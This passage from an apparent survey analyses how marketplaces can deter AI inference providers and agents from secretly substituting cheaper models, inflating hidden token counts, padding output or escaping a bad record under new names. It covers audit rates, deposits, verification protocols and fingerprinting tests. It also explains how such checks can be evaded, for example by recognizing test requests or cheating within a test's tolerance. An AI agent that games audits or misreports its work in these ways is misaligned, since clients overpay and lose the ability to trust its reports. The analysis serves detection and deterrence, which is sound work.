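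The platform must not let the agent find out which jobs it will check until the agent has delivered them. A client that buys only once has no reason to pay for a check. Suppose a check costs the client 0.80 and entitles it to a full refund of 1.00 if the agent cheated. The check is worth buying only if the chance of cheating is at least 80%, but a client that thought the chance was above 62.5% would not have bought the job. The platform therefore has to commit to checking agents it believes are honest, and charge all its clients for the checks.

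Players who deal with each other for a long time can manage without a platform. Eiichi Miyagawa, Yasuyuki Miyahara and Tadashi Sekiguchi proved a folk theorem in 2008 for games where observation is expensive. In each period, every player decides whether to pay to see exactly what the others did. If the players are patient enough, they need to look only rarely, so they can come as close as they like to the payoffs they could sustain with free observation, however much each observation costs.

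Cryptographers have made a similar compromise. Most security definitions allow cheating to succeed with only negligible probability. In 2007 Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell proposed a weaker standard for "covert" adversaries, who are willing to cheat but don't want to get caught. It requires only that honest parties catch cheating with some fixed probability, called the deterrence factor.

In one of their protocols, two parties compute a result from private inputs. The first party prepares several encrypted copies of the computation. The second opens all but one, chosen at random, to inspect them, then uses the remaining copy. A single bad copy escapes inspection half the time with two copies and a tenth of the time with ten. Making escape practically impossible takes much more work.

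A 50% chance of exposure is enough only if exposure costs the agent enough, which in the running example means at least 1.00, or the margin on five jobs. The client also has to convince others that the agent cheated, since the client could be lying. Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi addressed this in 2012 with covert protocols that give the honest party a certificate of the cheating that anyone can verify.

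### Adding a deposit

An agent with no future business to lose can put up a deposit S instead. If it forfeits the whole deposit when it fails a check, the condition becomes

a × (S + δr/(1 − δ)) ≥ s.

At an audit rate of 2.5%, an agent that is about to leave the market needs a deposit of 20. An agent with δ = 0.9 has future margins worth 1.80, so it needs a deposit of 18.20. These deposits are large compared with a price of 1.00, but the agent gets the money back if it stays honest. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a deposit of 20 costs 1.00 a year, or less than 0.003 per job if the agent does one job a day.

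The deposit must be larger if an agent can do many jobs before the result of any check arrives. Suppose the agent saves 50 by cheating on 100 jobs at once, and the platform catches it with a probability of 92%. A deposit of 20 is then too small to deter it. The deposit has to be at least about 54, which is only 0.54 per job because an agent that cheats on many jobs is very likely to fail at least one check. Platforms therefore need to tie deposits to the amount of unchecked work and check that work quickly.

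### When the checks make mistakes

Real checks are not perfect. The same model can give different outputs on different hardware, so an honest job sometimes fails a re-run. Let f and d now be the probabilities that a checked job fails when the agent was honest and when it cheated. Since the platform checks only a fraction a of jobs, the chance that any given job leads to a failure is af for an honest agent and ad for a cheat. With these values, the earlier formula for noisy ratings gives the agent's best average profit as

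v = r − s × af/(ad − af) = r − s × f/(d − f).

The audit rate cancels out, as the discount factor did. Suppose f is 1% and d is 99%. If a platform checks 5% of a very patient agent's jobs, a false alarm occurs about once in 2,000 honest jobs, and clients have to refuse about the next 52 jobs after each alarm to deter cheating. If the platform checks only 2.5%, false alarms are half as common, but each suspension has to last twice as long. Either way, trade stops about 2.6% of the time and the market loses 0.018 per job.

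The audit rate needed for deterrence becomes s(1 − δ)/(δ(d − f)v), or 2.6% at δ = 0.99. This rate still tends to zero as δ approaches 1, and so does the cost of checking, but the loss from false alarms remains.

That loss is less than a tenth of the loss under ratings, and a platform can reduce it in several ways. One is to repeat a check, which it usually can't do with a client's rating. If errors are independent and the platform punishes an agent only after two failed re-runs of the same job, f falls to 0.01% and the loss from 0.018 to about 0.0002. But errors may not be independent. If a particular chip always rounds numbers differently, every re-run will fail the same way.

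The platform could instead let an agent clear itself with a proof after a failed check. At δ = 0.99, an honest agent would need a proof for about one job in 4,000. At 80 per proof, this adds 0.02 per job, slightly more than the loss from false alarms. At δ = 0.999, however, checks and proofs together cost only 0.004 per job, compared with 0.020 if the platform suspends agents after false alarms. The cost keeps falling as δ approaches 1, so proofs in the few disputed cases can remove the permanent loss, provided the agent ran its model in a form it can prove.

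Deposits are a third option, because forfeiting one transfers money without stopping trade. An honest agent loses an average of 0.005 per job to false alarms, which its margin easily covers. The risk is harder for a small agent to bear, since losing a deposit of 20 cancels the profit from 100 jobs. The forfeited deposit also shouldn't go to whoever performs the check, because they would then profit from failing honest work.

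### Auditing false claims

Checks can also deter misreporting. Rationing claims works only if the platform knows how often they should be true. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) shows how a small number of audits can replace this knowledge. As in Blanchard and Jaillet's model, a planner gives a resource to one of K agents in each of T rounds, based on their reports. Here the planner can also audit the winner and learn how much it actually values the resource. The planner can exclude a liar from all later rounds, but cannot take back the resource or impose a fine.

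In the simplest scheme, the planner audits each winner with a fixed probability p. With K agents who each value the resource at no more than 1 per round, the total welfare loss is at most K(K − 1)/p. This limit doesn't depend on the number of rounds, T, but the expected number of audits is pT. With ten agents and p = 5%, the loss is at most 1,800, and a million rounds require an expected 50,000 audits.

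Their main scheme, AdaAudit, audits an agent more often when it has less future benefit to lose. This is the same principle as in the audit-rate formula, applied to a market with a known closing date. With R rounds left, an agent's audit rate is roughly proportional to 1/R, and adding these rates up over all rounds gives a total that grows only with the logarithm of T. The scheme achieves:

- a total welfare loss of at most K²;
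- an expected number of audits of O(K³ log T/c), where c is a minimum value that at least one agent always places on the resource.

Near the end of the game, even certain exclusion is too small a loss to keep an agent honest. The planner audits every winner at that stage, so each agent can win by lying only once.

Suppose ten agents win equally often and c is 0.5. AdaAudit's formula then implies about 47,000 audits in a million rounds, not counting those needed to estimate how often each agent wins. That is only slightly fewer than the 50,000 at a fixed rate of 5%, but the limit on the loss falls from 1,800 to 100. In a hundred million rounds, the formula implies about 84,000 audits, compared with 5 million at the fixed rate.

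Agents might try to distort the planner's estimates of how often they win, since these estimates determine their audit rates. AdaAudit therefore lets agents object to the estimates. If an estimate is too high, the agent faces too few audits, so its rivals have a reason to object. If it's too low, the agent itself will object.

Dai and colleagues also prove limits on how small any such scheme can make the loss. In some markets the loss grows at least in proportion to the number of agents, even if the planner knows how they value the resource. In others, it grows at least as fast as √(T/log T) if the planner uses fewer than a certain constant number of audits.

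Noisy audits weaken the guarantee. If each audit has a probability ε of giving an arbitrary result, the upper limit on the loss gains a term proportional to εT log T. This limit does not rule out a permanent loss in every round, though the actual loss could be well below it. Even with perfect audits, the theorem guarantees only that AdaAudit has one good equilibrium, and there may be worse ones.

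### Deposits that shrink

Some services that sell language-model inference already combine random checks with deposits. They make these deposits through restaking, in which cryptocurrency pledged to help secure the Ethereum blockchain also serves as a deposit for other services. A provider that fails a check typically forfeits only a fraction of its deposit. Shang and colleagues prove that a service can pass the usual single-round test, in which the expected penalty is at least the saving from cheating, and still fail to deter cheating over many rounds.

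Suppose a provider in the running example has a stake of 100, is checked on 2.5% of jobs and forfeits 20% of its remaining stake each time it fails a check. The expected penalty for its first substitution is 2.5% of 20, or 0.50, which equals the saving. After one failed check, its stake is 80 and the expected penalty falls to 0.40, but substitution still saves 0.50. If clients keep buying, a provider with δ = 0.99 can earn 36.6 in present value by cheating on every job, compared with 20 from honest work.

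Patience makes this problem worse, because a provider that cheats keeps its business, and a patient provider gives more weight to the many later jobs on which it can cheat at less risk. If α is the fraction forfeited and a is the audit rate, the initial stake must be 1 + δaα/(1 − δ) times the single-round minimum. This factor is only about 1.04 when δ is 0.95, a is 1% and α is 20%, but it grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

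Taking the whole stake and excluding the provider solves the problem, because a cheat then loses all its future income. In Shang and colleagues' simulations, this made every form of strategic cheating unprofitable. They argue against it because one mistaken check would ruin an honest provider. Their alternative has three parts:

- The service checks a provider more often when indirect signs, such as unusual response times or token patterns, suggest substitution.
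- It takes a larger share of the stake from a provider with a suspicious record.
- It can still take part of the stake for a set period after the provider asks to withdraw it.

Checking suspicious providers more often saves money. In one calculation at δ = 0.95, this approach cuts the audit rate for unsuspected providers from 37% to 14.5%. The calculation assumes that an honest provider never looks suspicious. If a cheaper model could imitate all the indirect signs, the scheme would work no better than random checks.

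In simulations with a basic penalty of 20% of the stake, cheating and then leaving was no longer profitable on average, but a provider that cheated at the most profitable constant rate still earned about 3% more than an honest one. Raising the basic penalty to 30% eliminated that gain. The theorem behind the scheme covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate.

Shang and colleagues estimate that, at δ = 0.95, cheating would earn providers 1.5% to 8.2% more than honesty in three existing designs, including EigenAI. These figures appear too high because the formula behind them assumes that stakes barely pass the single-round test. Shang and colleagues put actual stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward for a query, audit rates at 0.5% to 1% and penalties at 10% to 25% of the stake. The expected penalty for a substitution is then at least 0.5 times the reward, while the saving is at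 most 0.4 times the reward, which satisfies even the stricter condition for repeated play. The theorem is a good reason not to set stakes near the minimum, but it doesn't show that these services are insecure.

### Probation

*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) combines deposits with reputation. It models networks that pay independent hardware owners to provide services such as storage, wireless coverage or computing. A provider that fails a check forfeits part of its deposit and goes on probation, where it earns less. It must top up the deposit before working again, so the amount at stake never shrinks. Because software applies the penalties automatically, nobody has to decide whether a threat is worth carrying out.

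Cheating is unprofitable if the forfeited money plus the discounted cost of demotion is at least the gain from cheating divided by d − f. The deterrence ratio, as Qazi calls it, is the largest value of this ratio over all the ways a provider might cheat. In the running example, with f = 1% and d = 99%, it is 0.51 if the network checks every job and 20.4 if it checks 2.5% of them.

Adding more levels of probation can weaken a provider's incentive to work honestly. If several levels offer the same low pay, a provider on the lowest one gains little by passing a check and moving up to the next. Qazi proves that a single level is enough.

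Demotion works only if providers in good standing are paid well. In one of Qazi's examples, the work costs a provider 10 per period, the deterrence ratio is 20 and deposits cannot exceed 10. The network then has to pay 13.5 during probation and about 24 in good standing. As in Klein and Leffler's model, honest providers need a profit margin large enough that they fear losing it.

Qazi considers inference one of the hardest services to police, because the deterrence ratio grows without limit as cheap substitutes become harder to tell from the real model.

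### Better checks for inference

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) aims to eliminate false alarms by making inference reproducible byte for byte. Each request specifies the GPU type, software versions and random seed, so an honest re-run produces identical output. The operator signs a receipt and publishes it with an encrypted copy of the request and response.

For a limited time afterward, anyone can ask a few randomly chosen verifiers to repeat the job. This "light audit" carries no penalty, but if it reveals a mismatch, the next step is a full challenge, in which a larger committee re-runs the job inside protected hardware. The operator forfeits stake unless at least two-thirds of the committee's votes confirm its output. The scheme assumes that the hardware is secure and that the holders of at least two-thirds of the verifiers' stake are honest.

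Alves and colleagues expect the system to cost little more than ordinary inference, because verifiers re-run jobs only in a dispute. But operators are honest only if someone also checks undisputed jobs. One-time clients won't pay for these checks, so a market like the running example would need other funding for light audits of about 2.5% of jobs.

Providers of closed models may be unwilling to fix their hardware and software so rigidly. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, design audits that tolerate small numerical differences:

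1. The provider publishes a commitment to a full-precision version of its model.
2. It runs its usual version for clients and commits to a record of the scores behind each choice of token.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other client's, and asks for evidence only after it has received the answers.
4. The provider feeds the same tokens through the full-precision model and proves how far the two sets of scores differ.
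5. The auditor flags a response if too many of the differences are large.

The thresholds are strict, to protect honest providers. In tests on four models, the audits flagged at least 42% of responses from a smaller substitute model, but as few as 1.3% when the provider ran the right model at lower numerical precision. The estimated false-alarm rate, below 0.001%, is an extrapolation because none of the honest responses in the tests triggered a flag.

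Low detection rates do little harm when false alarms are this rare. With f = 0.001% and d = 1.3%, the loss from false alarms in the running example is about 0.001 per job, compared with 0.19 under noisy ratings. But the agent has to be very patient. Even if the platform audited every job, δ would have to be about 0.995.

A large provider can compensate for low detection rates with many audits. Suppose the provider substitutes a tenth of its responses, and auditing a substituted response has a 1% chance of exposing it. About 3,000 random audits then give a 95% chance of catching the provider, whether it handles a million requests or a billion. Recording the scores slows the service by 1% or less. Each audited request takes 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference, but fewer than one request in 100,000 is audited. The prototype relies on protected hardware for the proofs, so it does not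 yet offer a purely cryptographic guarantee.

Guo and colleagues suggest rejecting a provider if more than three of a day's 3,000 audits raise a flag. An honest provider would fail this test less than once in ten million days. But the test is weak against occasional cheating, since a provider that used lower precision on 1% of requests would fail it only about once in 1,400 days. Adding up the flags over a longer period would help. In 100 days, such a provider would collect about 39 flags, and an honest one no more than about three.

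Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduce the work a proof requires by covering only part of each job. The provider divides the computation into chunks and commits to the numbers that pass between them. The auditor then picks a few chunks at random, and the provider must prove those and the chunks that contain the client's prompt and the answer.

For Llama-2-70B, the computation has 163 chunks, 161 of which can be randomly selected for checking. An auditor who checks three of them has a 3-in-161 chance, or 1.9%, of finding a single false chunk. The penalty for cheating therefore has to be about 54 times the gain, or 537 times if the auditor examines only a tenth of jobs. In the running example, these penalties come to 27 and 268. At δ = 0.99, an agent's future business is worth 19.80, so the agent would also need a deposit of at least 7 in the first case and almost 250 in the second.

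These figures are for a provider that falsifies one chunk, which would save it very little. To save 0.50 of the 0.80 that a job costs, it might have to falsify about 100 of the 161 chunks, assuming they all cost about the same. Three random selections would catch that 95% of the time, and a penalty of 0.53 would be enough to deter it. Lim and Yong caution that a provider may find ways to save computation without falsifying many chunks, so a penalty of 0.53 may not be enough in practice. Sampling is least effective against a provider that changes one step to alter the answer.

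The random selection of chunks to audit has to come from outside the provider, after the provider has committed to its work. If the provider's own commitments determine the selection, the provider can keep changing them until the selection misses the false chunk. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, and with the settings for the larger model, the first attempt would nearly always succeed.

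Lim and Yong also prove twelve requests together in less than a sixth of the time that separate proofs would take. The twelve requests share one random selection, so they count as a single audit in the deterrence calculation. The method is still far from practical for large models. The one complete run on Llama-2-70B took almost 14 hours after setup, nearly all of it running the model in the integer form that the proof requires. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the protocol in its own inference network.

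### Which agents to check

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose combining several of these methods. They recommend breaking a task into pieces small enough to verify, and agreeing on how to verify each piece before handing it over. Depending on the piece, the client could inspect the result, hire an auditor, require a cryptographic proof or compare the answers of several agents. They would also give agents with good records more freedom and less oversight.

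Breaking up a task can make cheating easier to detect. In the earlier example of a researcher and a writer, the client could find out which of them cut corners by checking the researcher's notes separately. But the extra checks cost money, and some work doesn't divide into parts that a client can judge one at a time.

Reducing oversight of agents with good records is riskier. An agent with a perfect record that plans to do only one more job after this one has at most 0.20 to lose, and no audit rate would stop it from cheating to save 0.50. A platform that checks its most trusted agents least would miss this kind of cheating. AdaAudit avoids the problem because everyone knows when the market will close, and it audits every winner near the end. A platform usually doesn't know when an agent intends to leave, but it can keep the agent's deposit until it has checked a sample of its last jobs.

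## Can clients tell afterwards that they were cheated?

A platform can check a job by running it again, but only if it has the model. Most clients have only the text they received. Reputation can deter substitution only if substitution changes that text recognizably, so that the detection rate d exceeds the false-alarm rate f. Clients can usually recognize the output of a much weaker model. A slightly compressed version of the right model is harder to spot, and a false claim about hidden reasoning leaves no trace in the text.

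### A different model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the provider's replies with replies to the same prompts from a copy of the model that the client trusts. The test counts how often two replies have the same token in the same position. If replies match less often between the two sets than within each set, the provider is probably running something else. With ten replies to each of 25 prompts and the false-positive rate f set at 5%, the test distinguished different models in every trial, except for some pairs of Llama models, which it told apart about 75% of the time. Cai and colleagues cite trained classifiers that are about 98% accurate at telling different models' writing apart and about 80% accurate at telling larger models from smaller ones in the same series.

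To get trustworthy replies for comparison, a client can run an open model itself, but for a closed model it has to use the developer's own service. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model gives the same answer every time but other models often answer differently. The answer doesn't have to be correct. Across 16 models, the method caught all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 honest trials. Testing a seller of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

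These comparisons can expose a reseller, but not a developer that serves everyone a smaller model than it advertises, because the replies used for comparison would come from the smaller model too. A client that had kept old replies could at best show that something had changed.

### Honest providers also differ

Two honest providers can run the same model with different settings, such as the amount of randomness, penalties for repeated words or hidden instructions of their own. A test that treats these differences as cheating will flag honest providers. When *API-TAIL* left word-repetition penalties out of its list of acceptable settings, for example, it flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time.

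*API-TAIL* scores how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model. It then adjusts for any shift across the whole batch, since a provider's settings affect all its replies, and counts the replies that still look out of place. When the same study made Gao and colleagues' test equally tolerant of honest differences, the test never caught a provider that used a different model for 10% of 200 requests. When Fang and colleagues ran the test without this tolerance, it caught every substitution but also flagged honest providers in 29 of 30 trials.

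The table shows the loss that such error rates would cause in the running example. The formula for false alarms gives a loss of 1.75 × f/(d − f) per job, and honest trade stops when f/(d − f) exceeds 0.4. The calculation treats the time between two tests as one round, in which the agent substitutes on every job or on none. Zhang and colleagues measured their rates on six endpoints that they ran themselves, three honest and three dishonest. Fang and colleagues varied the instructions, randomness and access to reference documents. LLMmap identifies a model from its replies to a fixed set of questions, and IRIS looks for biases in a model's random choices.

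| Test | Trials by | f | d | f/(d − f) | Value lost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 95% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Model equality testing | Zhang and colleagues | 4.7% | 81% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| KBF | Fang and colleagues | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| IRIS | Fang and colleagues | 20% | 80% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| LLMmap | Fang and colleagues | 63% | 77% | 4.75 | 0.70 (no honest trade) |
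| Model equality testing | Fang and colleagues | 97% | 100% | 29 | 0.70 (no honest trade) |

In Zhang and colleagues' trials, both tests do better than the noisy ratings considered earlier, which cost 0.19 per job. In Fang and colleagues' trials, both are worse than having no test. The difference comes mostly from f, which depends on how much honest providers vary.

KBF's perfect score calls for some caution, since Fang and colleagues designed the method and chose the variations. They report 74 honest trials without a false alarm, including a later round with newer models. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 4%, which would mean a loss of 0.07.

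False alarms can also fall mainly on a few providers. On long replies from Google's Gemma model, *API-TAIL* flagged one honest endpoint 6.9% of the time and the other eight at most 0.7%. If the test always catches full substitution, these rates imply losses of 0.13 and at most 0.01 per job. Another endpoint, which disclosed that it added its own instructions to every request, failed 79% of tests on short replies and 99% on long ones. Repeating the test would not clear such a provider, but adding those instructions to the list of acceptable settings might.

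### Compressed models and shortened reasoning

A provider can cut costs without switching models by quantizing its model, which means storing the weights less precisely. Gao and colleagues' test detected quantized and watermarked models 77.4% of the time in the median case. When Cai and colleagues used the same test, it detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Their text classifiers correctly identified whether a reply came from the original or the quantized model 49% to 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

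However, quantization often does little harm. In Cai and colleagues' measurements, a quantized Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 77.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original. When quality drops this little, the provider may save more than the client loses, so total value can rise even though the client is overpaying.

Serious harm can be hard to detect too. The resellers whose Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints lost about 47 percentage points of accuracy on medical questions all passed Zhang and colleagues' fingerprint check for that model. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the right model but cut its reasoning short. These resellers would have a clean record in a reputation system based on fingerprints, but a client that graded their answers would notice the drop in accuracy.

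Grading answers can also miss a substituted model. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini endpoint had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On graduate-level science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scores 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9%, so a client would need many graded answers to tell them apart. The gap is wider on competition mathematics, where they score 14.4% and 3.3%. A useful public record would therefore include both fingerprinting and graded tasks, with some tasks hard enough to separate the models.

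### What audits of real sellers have found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies served Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced output that differed detectably from that of Meta's published weights. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 0.3 failures would be expected by chance. Some endpoints' output differed as much as that of an entirely different model would, and only two of the companies had disclosed changes that could affect output. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang, one of Gao's co-authors, co-founded Together.ai. A failure could reflect a badly implemented setting as easily as deliberate cost-cutting, but either way clients were not getting quite what they expected.

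The discrepancies are larger among gateways, which resell access to many companies' models. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them with questions on mathematics, science, geography and recent events. A classifier identified 97% of replies from OpenAI's own service as GPT-5. Among the gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%.

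Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 reseller endpoints, while a 5% false-alarm rate would produce an average of 1.4 false alarms. Six of the seven claimed to serve Claude models, which are among the most expensive. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and they flagged the cheaper version on five of these platforms and the more expensive version on one.

This pattern fits Klein and Leffler's argument that a seller needs a good margin to stay honest, though a higher price doesn't necessarily mean a higher margin. But when Zhang and colleagues compared 24 endpoints across three resellers, price did not predict how much accuracy clients lost. Price may be more useful for comparing one seller's tiers than for comparing different sellers.

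These samples show that the prospect of a bad reputation has not kept every seller honest, but none was random, so we cannot tell from them how common substitution is. One reason may be that few clients test what they buy. Zhang and colleagues found 187 research papers whose code used unofficial resellers, and most had passed peer review.

### Inflated bills

Clients can detect some overcharging with simple arithmetic. Lin and colleagues multiplied each gateway's reported token counts by its published prices and compared the result with the charge. The charges matched exactly at eight gateways, but one gateway charged 7.6% too much and another 62.8% too much. The gateway that overcharged most appeared to serve the right model at least 90% of the time for each of the three models reported, so a gateway that rarely substitutes models may still overcharge.

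The token count is harder to check, since a client who receives the word "Damascus" can't tell whether the model produced it as two tokens or four. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that overcharging can remain profitable even if the provider has to reveal the probabilities the model used to choose each token, because the provider can still find a plausible way to split the text into more tokens. They propose charging by the character, which any client can count, and show how a provider could switch without reducing its average profit margin.

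Charging by the character would not stop a provider from making replies longer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tried five ways of secretly padding output. Each made the average reply more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points on average. They detect padding by sending each question twice, once with an added request for a longer answer. The request makes an ordinary reply much longer but has much less effect on one the provider has already padded.

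Their test caught 85.1% of padding on average (d), with a false-alarm rate (f) below 2%, so f/(d − f) is at most about 0.024. If padding earned the agent an extra 0.50 per job, as substitution does in the running example, the loss from false alarms would be about 0.04 per job. Chen and colleagues flagged 7 of 15 commercial services, while a 2% false-alarm rate would account for only 0.3 flagged services on average.

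Clients have the least evidence of cheating when the model's reasoning is hidden. Several providers charge for the text a model generates while working out its answer, but show the client only a summary of it. Guo and colleagues point out that a false token count leaves no observable signal in the output. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Token Inflation* that an audit cannot establish the true count if all its evidence comes from the provider. For this kind of misreporting d is close to f, so there is almost no evidence on which to base a provider's reputation.

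Overbilling, like the margin that keeps an agent honest, causes a welfare loss only when it drives clients away. It also makes advertised prices misleading, because a provider that inflates its token counts can offer a lower price per token than an honest rival and still charge more for the job.

A fixed price per job, as in the running example, would remove the incentive to inflate counts. But the provider would then save money by reasoning less, which Zhang and colleagues suspect happened with Gemini-2.5-flash. The pricing therefore determines which kind of cheating clients need to look for, and they are more likely to notice poor answers than a false count of text they never see.

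Signed receipts can help when an agent buys through a broker. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that a broker can bill for one genuine receipt twice and leave out another. In their system, the provider signs a receipt for each call so that the client can check the broker's bill. This adds 54 to 66 milliseconds per request and leaves throughput between 94% and 107% of normal. The signature proves who issued the count but doesn't show that the count is correct. To show that, the provider would need to use protected hardware or commit to evidence that it can later prove.

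### Pooling many clients' tests

A client learns little from one answer, but many clients together could test a provider thoroughly. Some websites already check whether sellers serve the models they advertise. Some sellers also use badges to claim they have passed verification, though Zhang and colleagues describe such claims as unverifiable.

Suppose clients in the running example jointly test each provider once every 10,000 jobs, using 200 test requests. The requests cost 0.80 each, which adds 0.016 per job. If the test were perfect, the condition for honesty would be the same as under the grim trigger, but with testing periods in place of jobs. A provider would stay honest if it expected to remain in business for at least 3.5 testing periods, or 35,000 jobs. Many large providers would meet this condition, but not all resellers would. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified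 had closed by the time they finished their paper.

Pooled tests are weaker against a provider that cheats on only a few jobs. For tests on short replies, the table shows how often *API-TAIL* detected a provider that sometimes used the previous release of the advertised model.

| Share of requests substituted | Caught with 200 requests | Caught with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 10% | 33% | 62% |
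| 25% | 73% | 96% |

Other methods can also miss a provider that substitutes only some of its replies. With two rounds of questions, KBF catches a provider 95% of the time only when the substitution rate reaches 15% to 55%, depending on the models. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's replies with those of its quantized version, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag an honest provider.

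*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tests for substitution within a conversation. After eight turns, its test caught sellers about 35% of the time when they had replaced a quarter of the turns, 78% when they had replaced half, and 100% when they had replaced all of them. The false-alarm rate was between 1% and 11%, which for full substitution implies a loss of 0.02 to 0.22 per job.

More data helps clients detect rare cheating, up to a point. In a test that compares averages, halving the substitution rate halves the difference between honest and dishonest output, so clients need about four times as many requests to detect it. A large pool of clients could supply them. But a larger sample also makes harmless differences between honest providers easier to detect, so clients have to decide how much difference to tolerate, and a provider can cheat within that allowance.

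If the allowance lets a provider substitute on 5% of jobs, the market loses 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 per job, however patient the provider is. This loss is permanent, but it is less than a tenth of the loss under noisy ratings.

The allowance can be much larger for some substitutes. When the previous release ran on its developer's own platform and gave long replies, *API-TAIL* detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of 400 requests. If that release were as poor as the substitute in the running example, the loss would be 0.075 per job. *API-TAIL* detected the same release much more reliably when another company ran it, so how a provider runs a substitute can affect detection as much as which model it chooses.

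A provider may also recognize test requests and answer them with the right model. A provider that substitutes on 25% of ordinary jobs but recognizes 80% of test requests would substitute on only 5% of the tests. In the table above, that would reduce its chance of being caught with 200 requests from 73% to 9%. Fang and colleagues try to prevent this by regularly replacing their test questions with new ones that look ordinary.

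Clients could also use their real jobs as the test, since *API-TAIL* can score replies to ordinary prompts. The provider would then have no separate test requests to recognize. It could still treat some clients better than others, so the pool of clients would have to include those it is most likely to cheat. Clients would also have to share their prompts and replies with whoever runs the test.

Pooled testing can therefore partly replace cryptographic verification. It estimates how often a provider cheats, which is the information clients need to judge its reputation, but it can't show whether a particular answer came from the right model. A client with one very valuable job would still have reason to pay for a proof. Pooling also doesn't help clients check hidden reasoning counts, because the pooled reports contain no information about the true count.

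## Does a bad record stay with the agent that earned it?

The calculations so far assume that an agent with a bad record loses future business. Detecting a cheat achieves little if it can return under a new name, and an operator can register a new identity within seconds. Clients then see an agent with no record and can't tell whether it is an honest newcomer or a returning cheat.

### Why newcomers pay for free identities

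Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation survives when players can change their names for free. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each period. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2 while the partner loses 1, and two players who cheat each other earn nothing. After each period, a fraction α of the players leaves, and newcomers take their place. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but any player can exchange its name for a new one.

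If names were permanent, players could sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who had cheated in the previous period. If players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer. Players could instead agree to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. This would deter cheating, but one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

A more robust solution is for newcomers to accept being cheated by veterans some of the time. Anyone who cheats and changes its name has to go through this treatment again. If α is 10%, so that players stay for ten periods on average, veterans have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. The average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 per period instead of 1, so each player loses about half a unit over its stay.

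Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better than one that imposes dues on newcomers if the population is large and players sometimes make mistakes. Veterans must expect to earn more than newcomers, by enough that nobody gains from cheating and starting again under a new identity. Imposing dues only after periods with a lot of cheating would not work, because one player's conduct barely changes the total in a large population. The least wasteful way to create the gap is to transfer value from newcomers to veterans instead of destroying it, so honest newcomers lose out because others might cheat.

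### Returning after ten jobs

Suppose clients in the running example let a newcomer sell only the cheap model, openly and at its cost of 0.30, for its first ten jobs. A caught agent that returns under a new name then earns no margin for ten jobs. At δ = 0.99 this costs it 1.89, compared with 19.8 for permanent exclusion. The audit rate needed to deter substitution is the 0.50 saved by substituting divided by this loss, so it rises from 2.5% under permanent exclusion to 26%.

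More patience hardly helps, because the margins on ten jobs are never worth more than 2.00 in total. The audit rate therefore cannot fall below 25%, and re-running a quarter of all jobs costs 0.20 per job. Clients could lengthen the probation, but newcomers would then spend longer selling the worse model, which loses 0.30 per job. The table shows the cost of audits plus the loss from probation, assuming that audits are always correct and that δ is the probability that an agent stays in business for another job.

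| Jobs without a margin | Audit rate, δ = 0.99 | Loss per job, δ = 0.99 | Audit rate, δ = 0.999 | Loss per job, δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.22 | 25% | 0.20 |
| 30 | 9.7% | 0.14 | 8.5% | 0.075 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 0.20 | 2.6% | 0.048 |
| Permanent exclusion, no new names | 2.5% | 0.02 | 0.25% | 0.002 |

If the probation stays at ten jobs, the loss remains near 0.20 per job, about the same as under noisy ratings. If clients lengthen the probation as agents become more patient, the loss tends to zero roughly in proportion to √(1 − δ). With permanent names, the loss falls much faster, in proportion to 1 − δ.

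Clients cannot avoid the probation by checking newcomers more often. Even if they paid newcomers 0.80 for honest work and audited every job, a newcomer that cheated on its first job would save 0.50 and only have to begin its ten jobs again. It would lose about 0.18, because its first margin would come one job later.

### A reputation worth stealing

A good record also increases what an agent can gain by cheating. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli describe an agent's standing with two numbers between 0 and 1, its average score and the depth of the record behind that score. Together, these numbers determine how much business clients entrust to the agent. An honest agent earns a fixed fee on this business and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later scores. At any time it can instead steal a share θ of the business, pay to re-enter the market and start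 again with almost no reputation.

An extra unit of business adds θ to what the agent can steal today. If reputation changes slowly, it also adds fee/(1 − δ) to the value of staying honest. Without a deposit, the temptation to steal therefore grows with reputation when

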